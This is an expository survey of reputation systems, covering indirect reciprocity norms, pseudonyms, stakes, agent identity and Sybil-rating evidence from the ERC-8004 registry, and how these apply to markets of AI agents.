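Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that simple standing can be stable even with private opinions. They compared all 16 rules for judging a donor by its action and the recipient's reputation. In their model, everyone sees every act but judges it independently, with some chance of error.

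Simple standing works because it always approves of helping. Two agents that disagree about a recipient will still agree that a donor who helped it is good, so their disagreement doesn't spread to the donor. With 1% errors, agents cooperate about 98% of the time. Nearly all followers of the norm have a good reputation with 99% of the population, while nearly all defectors have one with only 2%. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* also found that approving of those who help bad recipients is crucial under private assessment. Only half of the leading eight norms approve when a good donor does this.

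With 10% errors, simple standing is stable if the benefit of help is three times the cost. But agents that think well of everyone can invade if the benefit is 20 times the cost, and image scorers can invade if it is only 1.1 times the cost.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out that these results, which seem to contradict the simulations in which simple standing failed, come from a different test. They asked whether a few agents with another rule could invade a population that already used simple standing. In the simulations, a norm also had to spread through a population of defectors. Simple standing does badly at this because it restores defectors' reputations too easily.

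### Graded scores

Schmid and colleagues also replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with scores from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for an act it approves of, subtracts one for an act it disapproves of, and treats agents with a score of at least 0 as good. An agent with a score of 5 must therefore lose six points before the observer refuses to help it, so a single misreading rarely matters.

With these scores, cooperation under standing, consistent standing and staying reached almost 90% with 5% misreadings and stayed above 80% with 10%. Judging also did much better than before. The other four norms still failed because they approve when one bad agent refuses to help another. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a successful norm under private assessment must disapprove of such refusals. Standing and staying do so, and they also approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, which makes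 them the most promising of the eight for agents that keep their own lists.

Graded scores also speed up recovery. After a single disagreement with no further errors, agents with graded scores took about N rounds to all agree again, where N is the population size. With only two labels, the number of rounds can grow as fast as N log N. In large enough populations, agents with graded scores agreed again before the disagreement led to any refusals.

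A scale with an intermediate number of levels gave the most cooperation, because finer scales protect honest agents from misreadings but also protect an agent that starts to cheat.

### Looking twice

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models observers who judge an agent by several of its acts. In the simplest version, called "look twice, forgive once", an observer picks two of the agent's past acts at random and considers the agent good if it approves of at least one.

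Suppose agents use stern judging and each follower has a bad reputation with 5% of the others. If opinions are independent, a donor and an observer disagree about a recipient 9.5% of the time. An observer that judges by one act will therefore think 9.5% of followers are bad, so disagreement grows. If an observer must see two bad acts before it considers a follower bad, it will think only 0.9% are bad, and disagreement nearly disappears.

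With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors in both helping and judging, the rule sustained cooperation in more than 99.8% of interactions under both stern judging and image scoring. A defector would have a good reputation with only about 4% of observers. The tolerance is essential, since observers that looked at two acts and required both to be good did worse than those that looked at one.

The rule also works when agents disagree about norms. When some agents used image scoring and others stern judging, populations in which every agent judged by two acts still cooperated more than 97.5% of the time.

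But agents can exploit the second chance. Suppose there are no errors and an agent refuses one recipient in ten at random. An observer will see two refusals only 1% of the time, so the agent loses about 0.05 in help but saves 0.1 by helping less. Michel-Mata and colleagues acknowledge that agents that help at random can invade a population that uses only this rule, though a mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep them out. The rule also cannot spread from a few agents in a population of defectors.

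### Gossip

Agents can also reduce disagreement by sharing opinions. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip stern judging requires. In their model, agents form private opinions and then gossip for T rounds before observing one another again. In each round, an agent replaces its opinion of every other agent with the opinion of a randomly chosen peer. After T rounds, the chance that two agents disagree is e^(−T/N) times what it was before the gossip.

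Let B be the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c, u the chance of misjudging an act and e the chance that intended help fails. Gossip prevents defectors from invading if B is greater than the minimum for public reputations, B* = 1/[(1 − 2u)(1 − e)], and

T/N > ln{ B(B − 1/(1 − u)) / [(B − 1/(2(1 − u)))(B − B*)] }.

With B = 5 and both error rates at 2%, T must be at least 0.12N. A million agents would need about 118,000 rounds of copying after every round of observation. About 56% of opinions would then be good, just enough to keep defectors out. Raising that share to 90% would take about a million rounds.

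Copying opinions is slow because wrong opinions spread as easily as right ones, and agents agree only when one opinion displaces the other by chance. Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklists work much faster because agents add entries instead of replacing opinions.

The damage from copying errors depends on the error rate per copy multiplied by the number of agents, N, so one error in a million copies does as much harm among a million agents as a 1% error rate does among a hundred. A bias towards good reports reduces the amount of gossip needed under stern judging. If copying errors are frequent, even a strong bias towards bad reports can help, because it makes agents agree.

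Kawakatsu and colleagues also showed that agents could get the same result by sometimes consulting a single shared source. In the example, they would have to adopt its opinion a third of the time to keep defectors out, and about 79% of the time for 90% of opinions to be good. The source can be any agent, even one no better informed than the others. Stern judging fails under private assessment mainly because agents make different mistakes, so a shared source helps by making their mistakes more alike.

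### A public rating body

If agents always consult the same source, reputations become public. Kessinger and Plotkin modelled a rating body that provides public reputations for a fee. In each round, every member of the body judges one randomly chosen act by each agent, and the body publishes a good rating for that agent if enough members approve.

Under stern judging with private opinions, everyone ends up defecting and earning nothing, so agents would be willing to pay a rating body up to their whole gain from cooperation. If the body has a single member that errs 2% of the time, that gain is 3.92 per round for each agent when b = 5 and c = 1. The body's revenue and the number of agents it must rate both grow in proportion to N, so a larger population need not mean a higher fee.

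Agents may try to benefit from the ratings without paying. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, proposed giving such agents a bad reputation. Kessinger and Plotkin calculated how often the body would have to audit agents. Agents that otherwise follow the norm will pay if their chance of being caught is greater than the fee as a share of the maximum. A fee of 10% of the maximum therefore requires auditing each agent in more than 10% of rounds. The body's members might also sell good ratings, so they need to be audited as well.

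### Costs in a large population

The table compares how the work grows with N under each remedy. For gossip, it uses the minimum from the example above.

| Remedy | Work for each agent | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating body | Pay a fee and look up each partner | Proportional to N |
| Copying peers' opinions | Copy about 0.12N² opinions after each round of observation | Proportional to N³ |
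| Graded scores on private lists | Keep a score for every other agent and watch most of their deals | Proportional to N² |
| Looking twice with image scoring | Read two entries in each partner's log | Proportional to N |

With a million agents, copying would require about 120 billion opinions per agent after each round of observation. Graded scores need only about a million entries per agent, which software can easily store, but each agent would also have to follow almost everyone else's deals.

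Looking at two acts takes little effort only with image scoring, where an observer reads two log entries whether there are a hundred agents or a billion. Under stern judging, the observer also needs an opinion of the recipient in each act. Unless it already kept a list of its opinions of everyone, it would have to look up two acts by each recipient, then two by each recipient of those acts, and so on.

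Such a log can also lower the fee a rating body could charge. The maximum fee of 3.92 assumes that agents would not cooperate at all without the body. If they already cooperate in more than 99% of their dealings by looking twice, they would gain almost nothing by paying for ratings. A rating body would be worth more to them if many agents exploited the second chance, or if defectors were so common that looking twice could not become established.

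## Can a reputation bind an agent that can be renamed, copied or replaced?

Agents attach each reputation to a name, whether they look up a public rating, keep their own lists or read entries in a log. An agent that can take a new name for free can start again under it, so no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. If the community treats newcomers as well as established agents, an agent can cheat, change its name and lose nothing. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how badly a community must treat newcomers to deter cheating, and how much the community loses by doing so.

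### Making newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick study a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1 and random matching, in which all agents see the full history of every name. An agent stays for another round with probability δ, and newcomers replace those that leave. If names were permanent, agents could sustain cooperation by defecting for one round against any agent that had just cheated. When new names are free, a cheater can return in the next round under a different name, and nobody can distinguish it from a genuine newcomer.

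One solution is to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer is expected to cooperate, while the established agent defects with probability q. A newcomer that cooperates counts as established from the next round on, while one that defects has to start again as a newcomer.

Suppose q is 0.585 and δ is 0.9, so a tenth of the agents in any round are newcomers. A newcomer then averages about −0.05 in its first round, and an established agent about 1.06 per round. An established agent that cheats gains 1 immediately. With probability 0.9 it is still active in the next round, where it starts again as a newcomer and gets 1.11 less than if it hadn't cheated. The expected loss is 1, just enough to deter it. In general, the dues deter cheating if δ(1 + δ)q is at least 1.

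When an established agent defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established agent gains 1, so the pair loses 1 in total. With the lowest q that deters cheating, the average payoff in a large population is

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

which is 0.947 if δ is 0.9 and 0.995 if δ is 0.99. Over its lifetime, a long-lived agent loses about half of what it earns in one round of mutual cooperation.

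Genuine newcomers have done nothing wrong, so a community would prefer to spare them dues. If nobody ever made mistakes, it could threaten to end all cooperation after a single defection, but like plain contagion, this threat fails once accidents happen. A milder rule would impose dues only after a round in which somebody had defected. In a large population, accidents happen in nearly every round, so newcomers would almost always face dues. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are rare, but the population is large enough for them to happen regularly, no equilibrium gives a significantly higher average payoff than dues do. Their proof covers agents that last at least three or four rounds on average.

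Dues stop working when agents have very short lives. When δ is below 0.618, which means an expected life of less than 2.6 rounds, the threat of becoming a newcomer again is too weak to deter defection, even if established agents always defect against newcomers.

### Withholding cooperation from new partners

A similar problem arises when partners can stay together as long as they like. In a model Wolitzky describes, each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner until one of them leaves. Both then get new partners, who know nothing about their past. If new partners cooperated immediately, an agent could cheat, leave and cheat again, earning 1 + g in every round.

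To prevent this, new partners defect against each other for T rounds and then cooperate for as long as they stay together. An agent that cheats an established partner gains g, but it must then go through T unproductive rounds with the next one. This deters cheating when

δ^(T+1) ≤ δ − (1 − δ)g.

With δ = 0.99 and g = 1, the right-hand side is 0.98. One round of waiting is not quite enough, because 0.99² is 0.9801, so T must be 2. Wolitzky gives the average payoff as δ^(T+1), or about 0.97. This slightly overstates the loss, because an agent with an expected life of a hundred rounds loses only its first two, which leaves δ², or 0.98.

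The table compares the two ways of treating newcomers when g = l = 1, where the required T is always 2.

| Expected lifespan in rounds | Average payoff with dues | Average payoff with two rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.998 |

Dues are less wasteful than waiting because the established agent gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas both partners lose while they wait. Friedman and Resnick argue for the same reason that starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is inefficient, and that it is better for newcomers to do something that benefits established agents. For example, when people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

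The two models differ in what happens to the partner of an agent that leaves. When a match breaks up in Wolitzky's model, both agents lose their history. When an agent changes its name, it loses its history but its former partner keeps its own in the next match. Wolitzky notes that this allows more equilibria with pseudonyms. Ghosh and Ray found in 1996 that a moderate share of committed defectors can help in the separation model, because they make it riskier to leave a good partner. New partners can then sometimes cooperate from the start.

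A community could also charge newcomers an entry fee. If it passed the money on to other members, the fee would in principle waste nothing. But the same sum matters more to some principals than to others. Suppose δ is 0.9, cheating gains 1, and a rich principal cares only a hundredth as much about money as a poor one. To deter the rich principal's agents, the fee for a new name must be at least 111. A poor principal's agent earns only about 10 over its lifetime, so it would never join.

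### When a good name is worth cashing in

In these models, an agent's gain from cheating does not depend on its reputation. But real buyers entrust larger jobs to agents with better records, so an established agent can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that an agent can either keep earning from or cash in by cheating.

In the paper's model, an agent handles business worth v in each round. v ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the agent's average rating and the length of the track record behind it. An honest agent earns a fee of 6% of v. A cheater takes 70% of v, pays a fixed cost to start over, and continues under a new name with v = 0.01. These baseline values are illustrative and were not estimated from a real market.

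The comparison is simplest if reputations change so slowly that v stays constant while the agent is honest. With δ = 0.9, a lifetime of honest fees is worth 0.06v/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6v. If starting over costs 0.05, cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.05, plus about 0.005 for the business the agent can expect under its new name. The agent therefore cheats only when v is above 0.45, so in this case buyers should worry about the agents with the best reputations.

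More patience can reverse this. With δ = 0.95, honest fees are worth 1.2v, which is more than an agent could steal. In general, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share an agent can steal is greater than f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee rate. The results below apply the paper's formula to different costs of starting over.

| Cost of starting over | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
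| 0 | Always cheats | Cheats if v is below 0.27 |
| 0.05 | Cheats if v is above 0.45 | Never cheats |
| 0.11 | Never cheats | Never cheats |

At δ = 0.9, the name-replacement cost that deters all cheating is less than two rounds' fees for an agent with the best possible record. A modest cost can thus make a large difference, but in both columns some agents have a reason to cheat if a new name is free.

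Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with ratings that respond to the quality of the agent's work. The simple formula was accurate when each round changed the record by about 0.1%, and less accurate at 10% and 20%. Agents generally cheated over a narrower range of records when they were more patient. The range was also generally narrower when cheating forced them to start again under a new name instead of keeping the old one with a lower rating. If one fraud barely lowers a long-standing average, a cheater doesn't need a new name. A market should therefore make a proven fraud count for much more than one bad review, though it can't leave a cheater that can change its name worse off than a newcomer.

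One weakness of the model is that buyers don't anticipate cheating. They give an agent more business as its record improves, even when it is about to cheat. Buyers who understood the agent's incentives could limit the size of each job, which would reduce both the temptation to cheat and the benefit of a good reputation.

### Stakes

A market can also require agents to post a stake, which they forfeit if somebody proves they cheated. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the stake is a fixed share of v, and the agent loses some income because it can't use the money elsewhere. Suppose the lost income is 3% of the stake per round. With δ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.05 for starting over, a stake of about 8% of v is enough to deter even the agents with the best records.

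An agent that works for only one round has no future business to lose, so its stake must provide nearly all of its incentive not to cheat. For the largest jobs, it would need to deposit about 61% of v. Stakes can replace reputation for short-lived agents, but only if somebody provides a deposit almost as large as the sum at risk.

Honest agents also pay for this protection, since a stake of 8% costs them about 4% of their fees. A larger stake can even make cheating more attractive relative to honest work, because over a long career an honest agent may give up more income on its deposit than a cheater would forfeit. This happens when the cost of tying up money is greater than 1 − δ per round. In the slow-changing version of the model, the effect never turns an honest agent into a cheater. Gatta and colleagues assume there that the cost rate is also below the fee rate, so agents patient enough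 for the effect to arise earn more from future fees than they could steal. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if stakes become so expensive that honest work no longer pays.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent with a better reputation gets more business but must post a larger stake to handle it, so it has less reason to spend money on improving its rating. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, preferably in assets that earn a return while staked.

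### Instance, version or operator

All these calculations depend on what counts as one agent. Chan (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have an identifier linked to information about the wider class of systems. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so an identifier for each one helps to trace what went wrong. It does much less to deter cheating, because a bad record can't hurt an instance that shuts down after one task.

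A record can last longer if it belongs to a particular version of an agent's software. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses a cryptographic fingerprint of the program as the agent's identifier and lets others check that the agent is running that program. But developers update their agents often. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that older reputation systems for computer networks were designed for fairly stable identities and did not deal with participants whose code changes.

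After an update, an agent's old record may be little help in judging how well it works now. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of version cancel earlier evidence and trigger new tests. This protects buyers from relying on outdated ratings but weakens the threat of exclusion. Suppose an operator expects to trade for a thousand rounds and updates its agent every 50 rounds on average. If each update wipes the record, a cheater can expect exclusion to last about 47 rounds instead of 999. The operator also usually knows when the next update is due, so it could cheat just before it.

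It would be safer if test results and quality ratings expired with the version they describe, while proven fraud stayed on the operator's record. This is consistent with Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's result that bad reports should outlast good ones. However, a fault in the software can look like fraud, and a later update may have fixed it.

An operator can also run many copies under one record. The shared record strongly deters a single copy from cheating, but it deters coordinated cheating only if it updates quickly. Suppose a thousand copies share a record and g = 1. If one copy cheats, it gains 1, but all thousand lose 1 in every later round once buyers see the report. That loss would deter cheating even if the operation had only a 0.1% chance of lasting another round. If all thousand cheat in the same round, the gain is also a thousand times larger, so δ must be at least 0.5, as for a fixed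 pair. If reports take 20 rounds to reach buyers, the copies can keep cheating until then, and the required δ rises to 0.966.

Deterring copies also depends on whether they care about the same things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty keeps misbehaving, so deterrence requires punishing both. For AI agents, the right unit to punish is likewise the group of instances that share a goal, which may be one instance, every copy of a model, or a swarm built from several models.

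Arbel and colleagues call finding such groups "thick" identification, as opposed to "thin" identification, which only links an agent's actions to a human principal. They argue that the law needs both, because a principal may be bankrupt or in another country, and even a careful one can't check every decision its agent makes.

One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and make contracts, and an AI could act for it only with the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies that shared control with the wrong AIs would lose their assets and disappear. Over time, each surviving company would behave like a single agent with assets to lose.

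This would attach a reputation to something that lasts longer than any single instance. But the argument relies on competition to remove badly run companies, which takes time, and on AIs responding to penalties as a rational company would. It also requires the record to follow the human owners. Otherwise they could close a disgraced A-corp and open another, as they could with a pseudonym, though at greater expense.

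### Tying agents to principals

For most current agents, it is simplest to attach the reputation to the principal, because the principal can lose future business even if each of its agents performs only one task. For a related reason, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that rating systems limit the influence of each principal instead of each address.

Chan and colleagues describe how to link an agent to a person or company by verifying the principal's identity and then connecting it to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. The link can be private. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. An identifier could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so that it could not escape blame by dividing a harmful task among them.

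Such links create risks. A leak could expose people to harassment, and the mere possibility of being identified may discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Attackers could use identifiers to find valuable agents and learn which services they visit, or could steal an identifier and trade under it. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

Certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

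Friedman and Resnick showed that a market can prevent name changes without learning who anyone is. An intermediary issues each person a single certificate for a given market and keeps a list of who has received one. The method works like a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
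2. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The applicant takes out the sheet and uses it as proof that the pseudonym is the only one they have in this market.

Cryptographic signatures can do the same electronically. The intermediary knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym belongs to whom, unless it can guess from the timing. If a principal's agents all had to trade under its one certificate, replacing an agent would not remove a bad record. Newcomers would not have to accept worse treatment until they had built a good record, and poor principals would not face a high entry fee. A principal could still borrow other people's certificates. Companies would need a separate rule, because one person can set up many of them.

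The market also has to choose how widely a certificate applies. If it covers only one kind of service, a cheater can move to another. If it covers all of an agent's trade, exclusion hurts more, but others can link everything the principal's agents do.

Little of this infrastructure exists yet for agents that trade on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes identity registries there as largely immature and notes that no central body can require agents to use them. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of people delegating tasks to agents and agents passing them on. But Friedman and Resnick's certificates don't have to be compulsory. If established agents refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks one, honest principals have a reason to apply, and those who want to keep changing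 names can't cheat established agents.

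## Who writes the records, and can they be trusted?

A certificate can stop a cheater from changing its name, but the name deters cheating only if somebody records what the agent did under it. Usually only the agent's last partner knows what it did. A buyer that paid for a code check and got a fake report already knows to avoid the seller, so a bad rating would protect only other buyers. If writing the rating costs even a fraction of a cent, a buyer that cares only about its own payoff won't do it.

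In Sugaya and Wolitzky's gossip scheme, agents' payoffs don't depend on who gets punished, so they gain nothing from lying about others or from telling the truth. A small bribe or threat could therefore change what they report.

### Ratings that go both ways

Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, so sellers could threaten to answer a bad rating with one of their own. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) cites early figures from Resnick and Zeckhauser. Only 0.3% of transactions drew a negative rating, but when one side left one, the other did the same more than 37% of the time. If a bad rating would cost a buyer a dollar in later trade, an honest complaint had an expected cost of about 37 cents and earned the buyer nothing.

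Some of these paired complaints may have been honest on both sides, but the timing suggests that many were not. Wolitzky reports that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found strong evidence of retaliation in eBay data from 2006 and 2007. Sellers disproportionately rated buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) also concludes that sellers seem to have waited for the buyer's rating and then matched it.

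In 2008 eBay switched to a one-sided system in which only sellers receive ratings. This removes the threat of retaliation but leaves no record of how buyers behave. The missing record hardly matters for the code check, where only the seller can cheat, but it matters more when both sides can, because second-order records need to show what each of them did. A market could instead keep two-sided ratings and publish them only when both are in, so that neither side can respond to the other's rating.

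Sellers have also bribed or harassed buyers over bad reviews, according to work by Tadelis cited in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*. The same paper cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although far more buyers said in a survey that they were dissatisfied. Partners can trade praise too. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (2016) found that users of peer-to-peer platforms return each other's ratings more often than chance would explain, and that a returned rating adds more to a reputation on average than an unreturned one. Drivers and passengers sometimes agree at the start of a ride to give each other five stars, and software agents could make the same deal automatically.

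A market can reward honest reports by comparing each buyer's report with another buyer's report on the same seller. Suppose nine in ten sellers fake 5% of their checks and the rest fake half. A buyer that received a fake check then expects a 29% chance that the next buyer from the same seller will also receive one. If the market paid a flat reward whenever two reports matched, the cheated buyer would earn more by reporting that its check was good. If the market instead pays 5 for two matching bad reports and 1 for two matching good ones, the cheated buyer expects 1.43 from telling the truth and 0.71 from lying. A buyer that received a real check expects 0.93 from telling the truth and 0.37 from lying. Under these payments, each buyer does better by being honest if it expects the other buyer to be honest.

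But buyers could also earn 5 each by always reporting bad checks. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) accounts for such equilibria and calculates limits on how much false information enters the record. The method also works only if one buyer's experience helps predict another's. It does when sellers differ in ability, but much less so when all sellers are equally able and each decides every time whether to cheat. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* finds payments that work in some settings of this harder case.

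### When agents edit their own records

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei studies what happens if agents can erase bad marks, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to delete reviews. After each round, an agent sees the mark it has earned and either keeps or erases it. Its next partner sees the marks the agent kept, but not their dates or how many rounds the agent has played.

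An agent can always keep its current record by erasing the latest mark, so cheating never worsens its prospects. The community can therefore motivate it only with rewards. Cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by at least the smaller of g and l, so it cooperates only if the good mark will raise its later payoffs by at least that much. Once its prospects can't improve, it does best to defect and erase every mark from then on. If agents live long enough, either most of them have reached this point or they rarely cooperated on the way there.

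Pei's proof separates two reasons for discounting the future that the discount factor δ usually combines. Let s be the chance that an agent survives to the next round, and let ρ be the weight it gives to a round it is sure to reach, so that δ = sρ. The share of rounds in which agents cooperate is then at most

[(1 − s)/(1 − δ)] × δ(1 + g + l)/min(g, l).

The table gives this limit for g = l = 1 and ρ = 0.99.

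| Expected lifespan in rounds | Highest possible share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

Whether an agent's life counts as long depends on ρ, which could be very close to 1 for agents that trade quickly. With one trade a minute and a discount rate of 5% a year, the limit falls below 100% only for agents that expect to last more than about 40 years. The theorem therefore has little bearing on fast software agents.

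Pei also shows that if agents can erase marks from first-order records and g is no greater than l, they never cooperate in any equilibrium that survives small random changes in payoffs, whatever their lifespan. This includes the donation game, where g equals l. Clark and colleagues found that first-order records which agents cannot edit support cooperation only when g is less than l, so letting agents erase marks removes cooperation in the one case where these records supported it.

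When g is greater than l, agents with intermediate lifespans can cooperate some of the time. In Pei's construction, a junior is an agent that has never cooperated, and a senior is one that has cooperated at least once. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, while seniors defect against everyone. A junior accepts a loss now to become a senior. But if agents live too long, there are so many seniors that becoming one is no longer worth the loss.

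These results hold even if erasing a mark has a small cost, but only if the erasure leaves no trace. A market could make gaps in the record visible by numbering every deal. A seller with 1,000 completed jobs and 40 reviews would then have to explain the 960 missing reviews. Public payment logs make such counts possible, although a missing review may only mean that the buyer didn't write one.

### A public registry in practice

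In ERC-8004, the public system for identifying and rating agents, a reviewer can revoke a rating, but it stays in the log, marked as revoked. The system also blocks an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can open another wallet and rate it from there. Other reviewers can rate an agent without having dealt with it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, covering 173,473 registered agents. It looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple names that one party controls and passes off as separate agents.

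| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

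The study's abstract describes the listed services as live, but its classification required only that an agent's file declare a service. The number of working agents may therefore be even lower.

To find Sybils, the study traced who first sent each reviewer's wallet the currency it needed to pay transaction fees. It flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet, including across blockchains. A shared funder suggests a shared owner but doesn't prove it, because customers of one cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from the exchange's wallet. The study excluded smart contracts as funders but describes no filter for exchanges. It calls the flagged groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. The method would miss an operator that funds each wallet from a different source.

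In some cases, the reviewers' behavior strengthens the evidence that they were Sybils. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were scores of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. The exact share of Sybils among reviewers is uncertain, but most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain clearly did not come from independent customers.

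Forging a reputation costs very little. On each chain, one top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The study recommends using a median or trimmed average and limiting each score. That would stop an attack that uses one huge number, but an attacker could still submit another 1,552 ratings for about four dollars at the median price on Base.

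ERC-8004's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count, rather than use the raw average as a measure of trust, and expected other services to rate the reviewers. The study found that such services do not yet exist, and the ratings contain little information they could use. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses.

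Requiring reviewers to cite a payment would not be enough to make ratings trustworthy. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. The registry doesn't check these citations, and even a real payment may have been between two wallets controlled by the same operator.

### Ratings computed from payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose calculating a seller's score from payments alone, without written ratings. They did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments. Their method counts a payment to an unfamiliar seller only if the payer also buys from a seller that the user of the score already pays.

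Suppose Ann has paid $4 to Bob's service. Carl has paid $8 to Bob's service and $8 to Dana's, which Ann has never used. The path from Ann to Dana runs through Bob and Carl, and its three links are worth $4, $8 and $8. If each link were a pipe of that width, at most 4 units could flow from Ann to Dana, so Dana's score from Ann's point of view is 4. When several paths connect them, the score is the maximum flow, which is the most that can flow through all the paths together.

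Now suppose Carl and Dana are Sybils with one owner. The owner can send $1,000 from Carl to Dana and lose only the transaction fee, but this does not strengthen the link between Bob and Carl. If Carl has paid Bob only $1, Dana's score is 1. To raise it to 4, the owner must spend $4 at Bob's service. Splitting the $4 among a hundred fake buyers makes no difference, because their links to Bob still total $4.

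Many sellers tie in the plain version, because no seller's score can exceed what the user has spent. An amplified version multiplies the width of the link from Ann to Bob by the number of Bob's other customers who also paid Dana. If a second customer has paid Bob and Dana $1 each, that link widens to 8 and Dana's score rises from 4 to 8. A Sybil's score still cannot exceed what its owner has spent at sellers the user already pays.

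Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. They used 90 days of payments to list the new sellers each of 813 buyers was most likely to choose next, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put its own seller at the top of all 813 lists.

| Method | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
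| Count all of a seller's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Count only customers who share a seller with the user | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified version predicts about as well as the simple count of customers who share a seller, but buying first place costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 cost is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, or about $10 per buyer, so an attack would be profitable only if the attacker could steal more than that per buyer on average. Attacking selected buyers is cheaper. First place on the list of the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291.

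These costs apply when the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. An operator that runs one honest, popular service could use it to recommend a dishonest one for little more than transaction fees. The attacker may also recover some of its spending by using or reselling the services it buys from honest sellers.

A more basic problem is that a payment shows only that somebody bought, not that they were satisfied. The buyer of the fake code check paid as much as it would have for a real one, and its payment raises the seller's score. Repeat purchases are better evidence, but 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Predictions were best when Ramji and colleagues weighted each link by the number of different days the buyer had paid. New buyers get no scores until they have made a purchase, and a new seller has none until somebody connected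 to the user buys from it.

### Limiting what a buyer can lose

Economists have also used maximum flow to explain lending between people. Wolitzky describes a study by Karlan and colleagues of two shantytowns in Lima, where residents borrowed from friends and friends of friends. In their model, the most one resident can credibly promise to repay another is the maximum flow between them through a network of friendships. If the borrower defaults, the friendships along the path end. The survey data supported several of the model's predictions, including that a chain of friends is only as useful as its weakest friendship.

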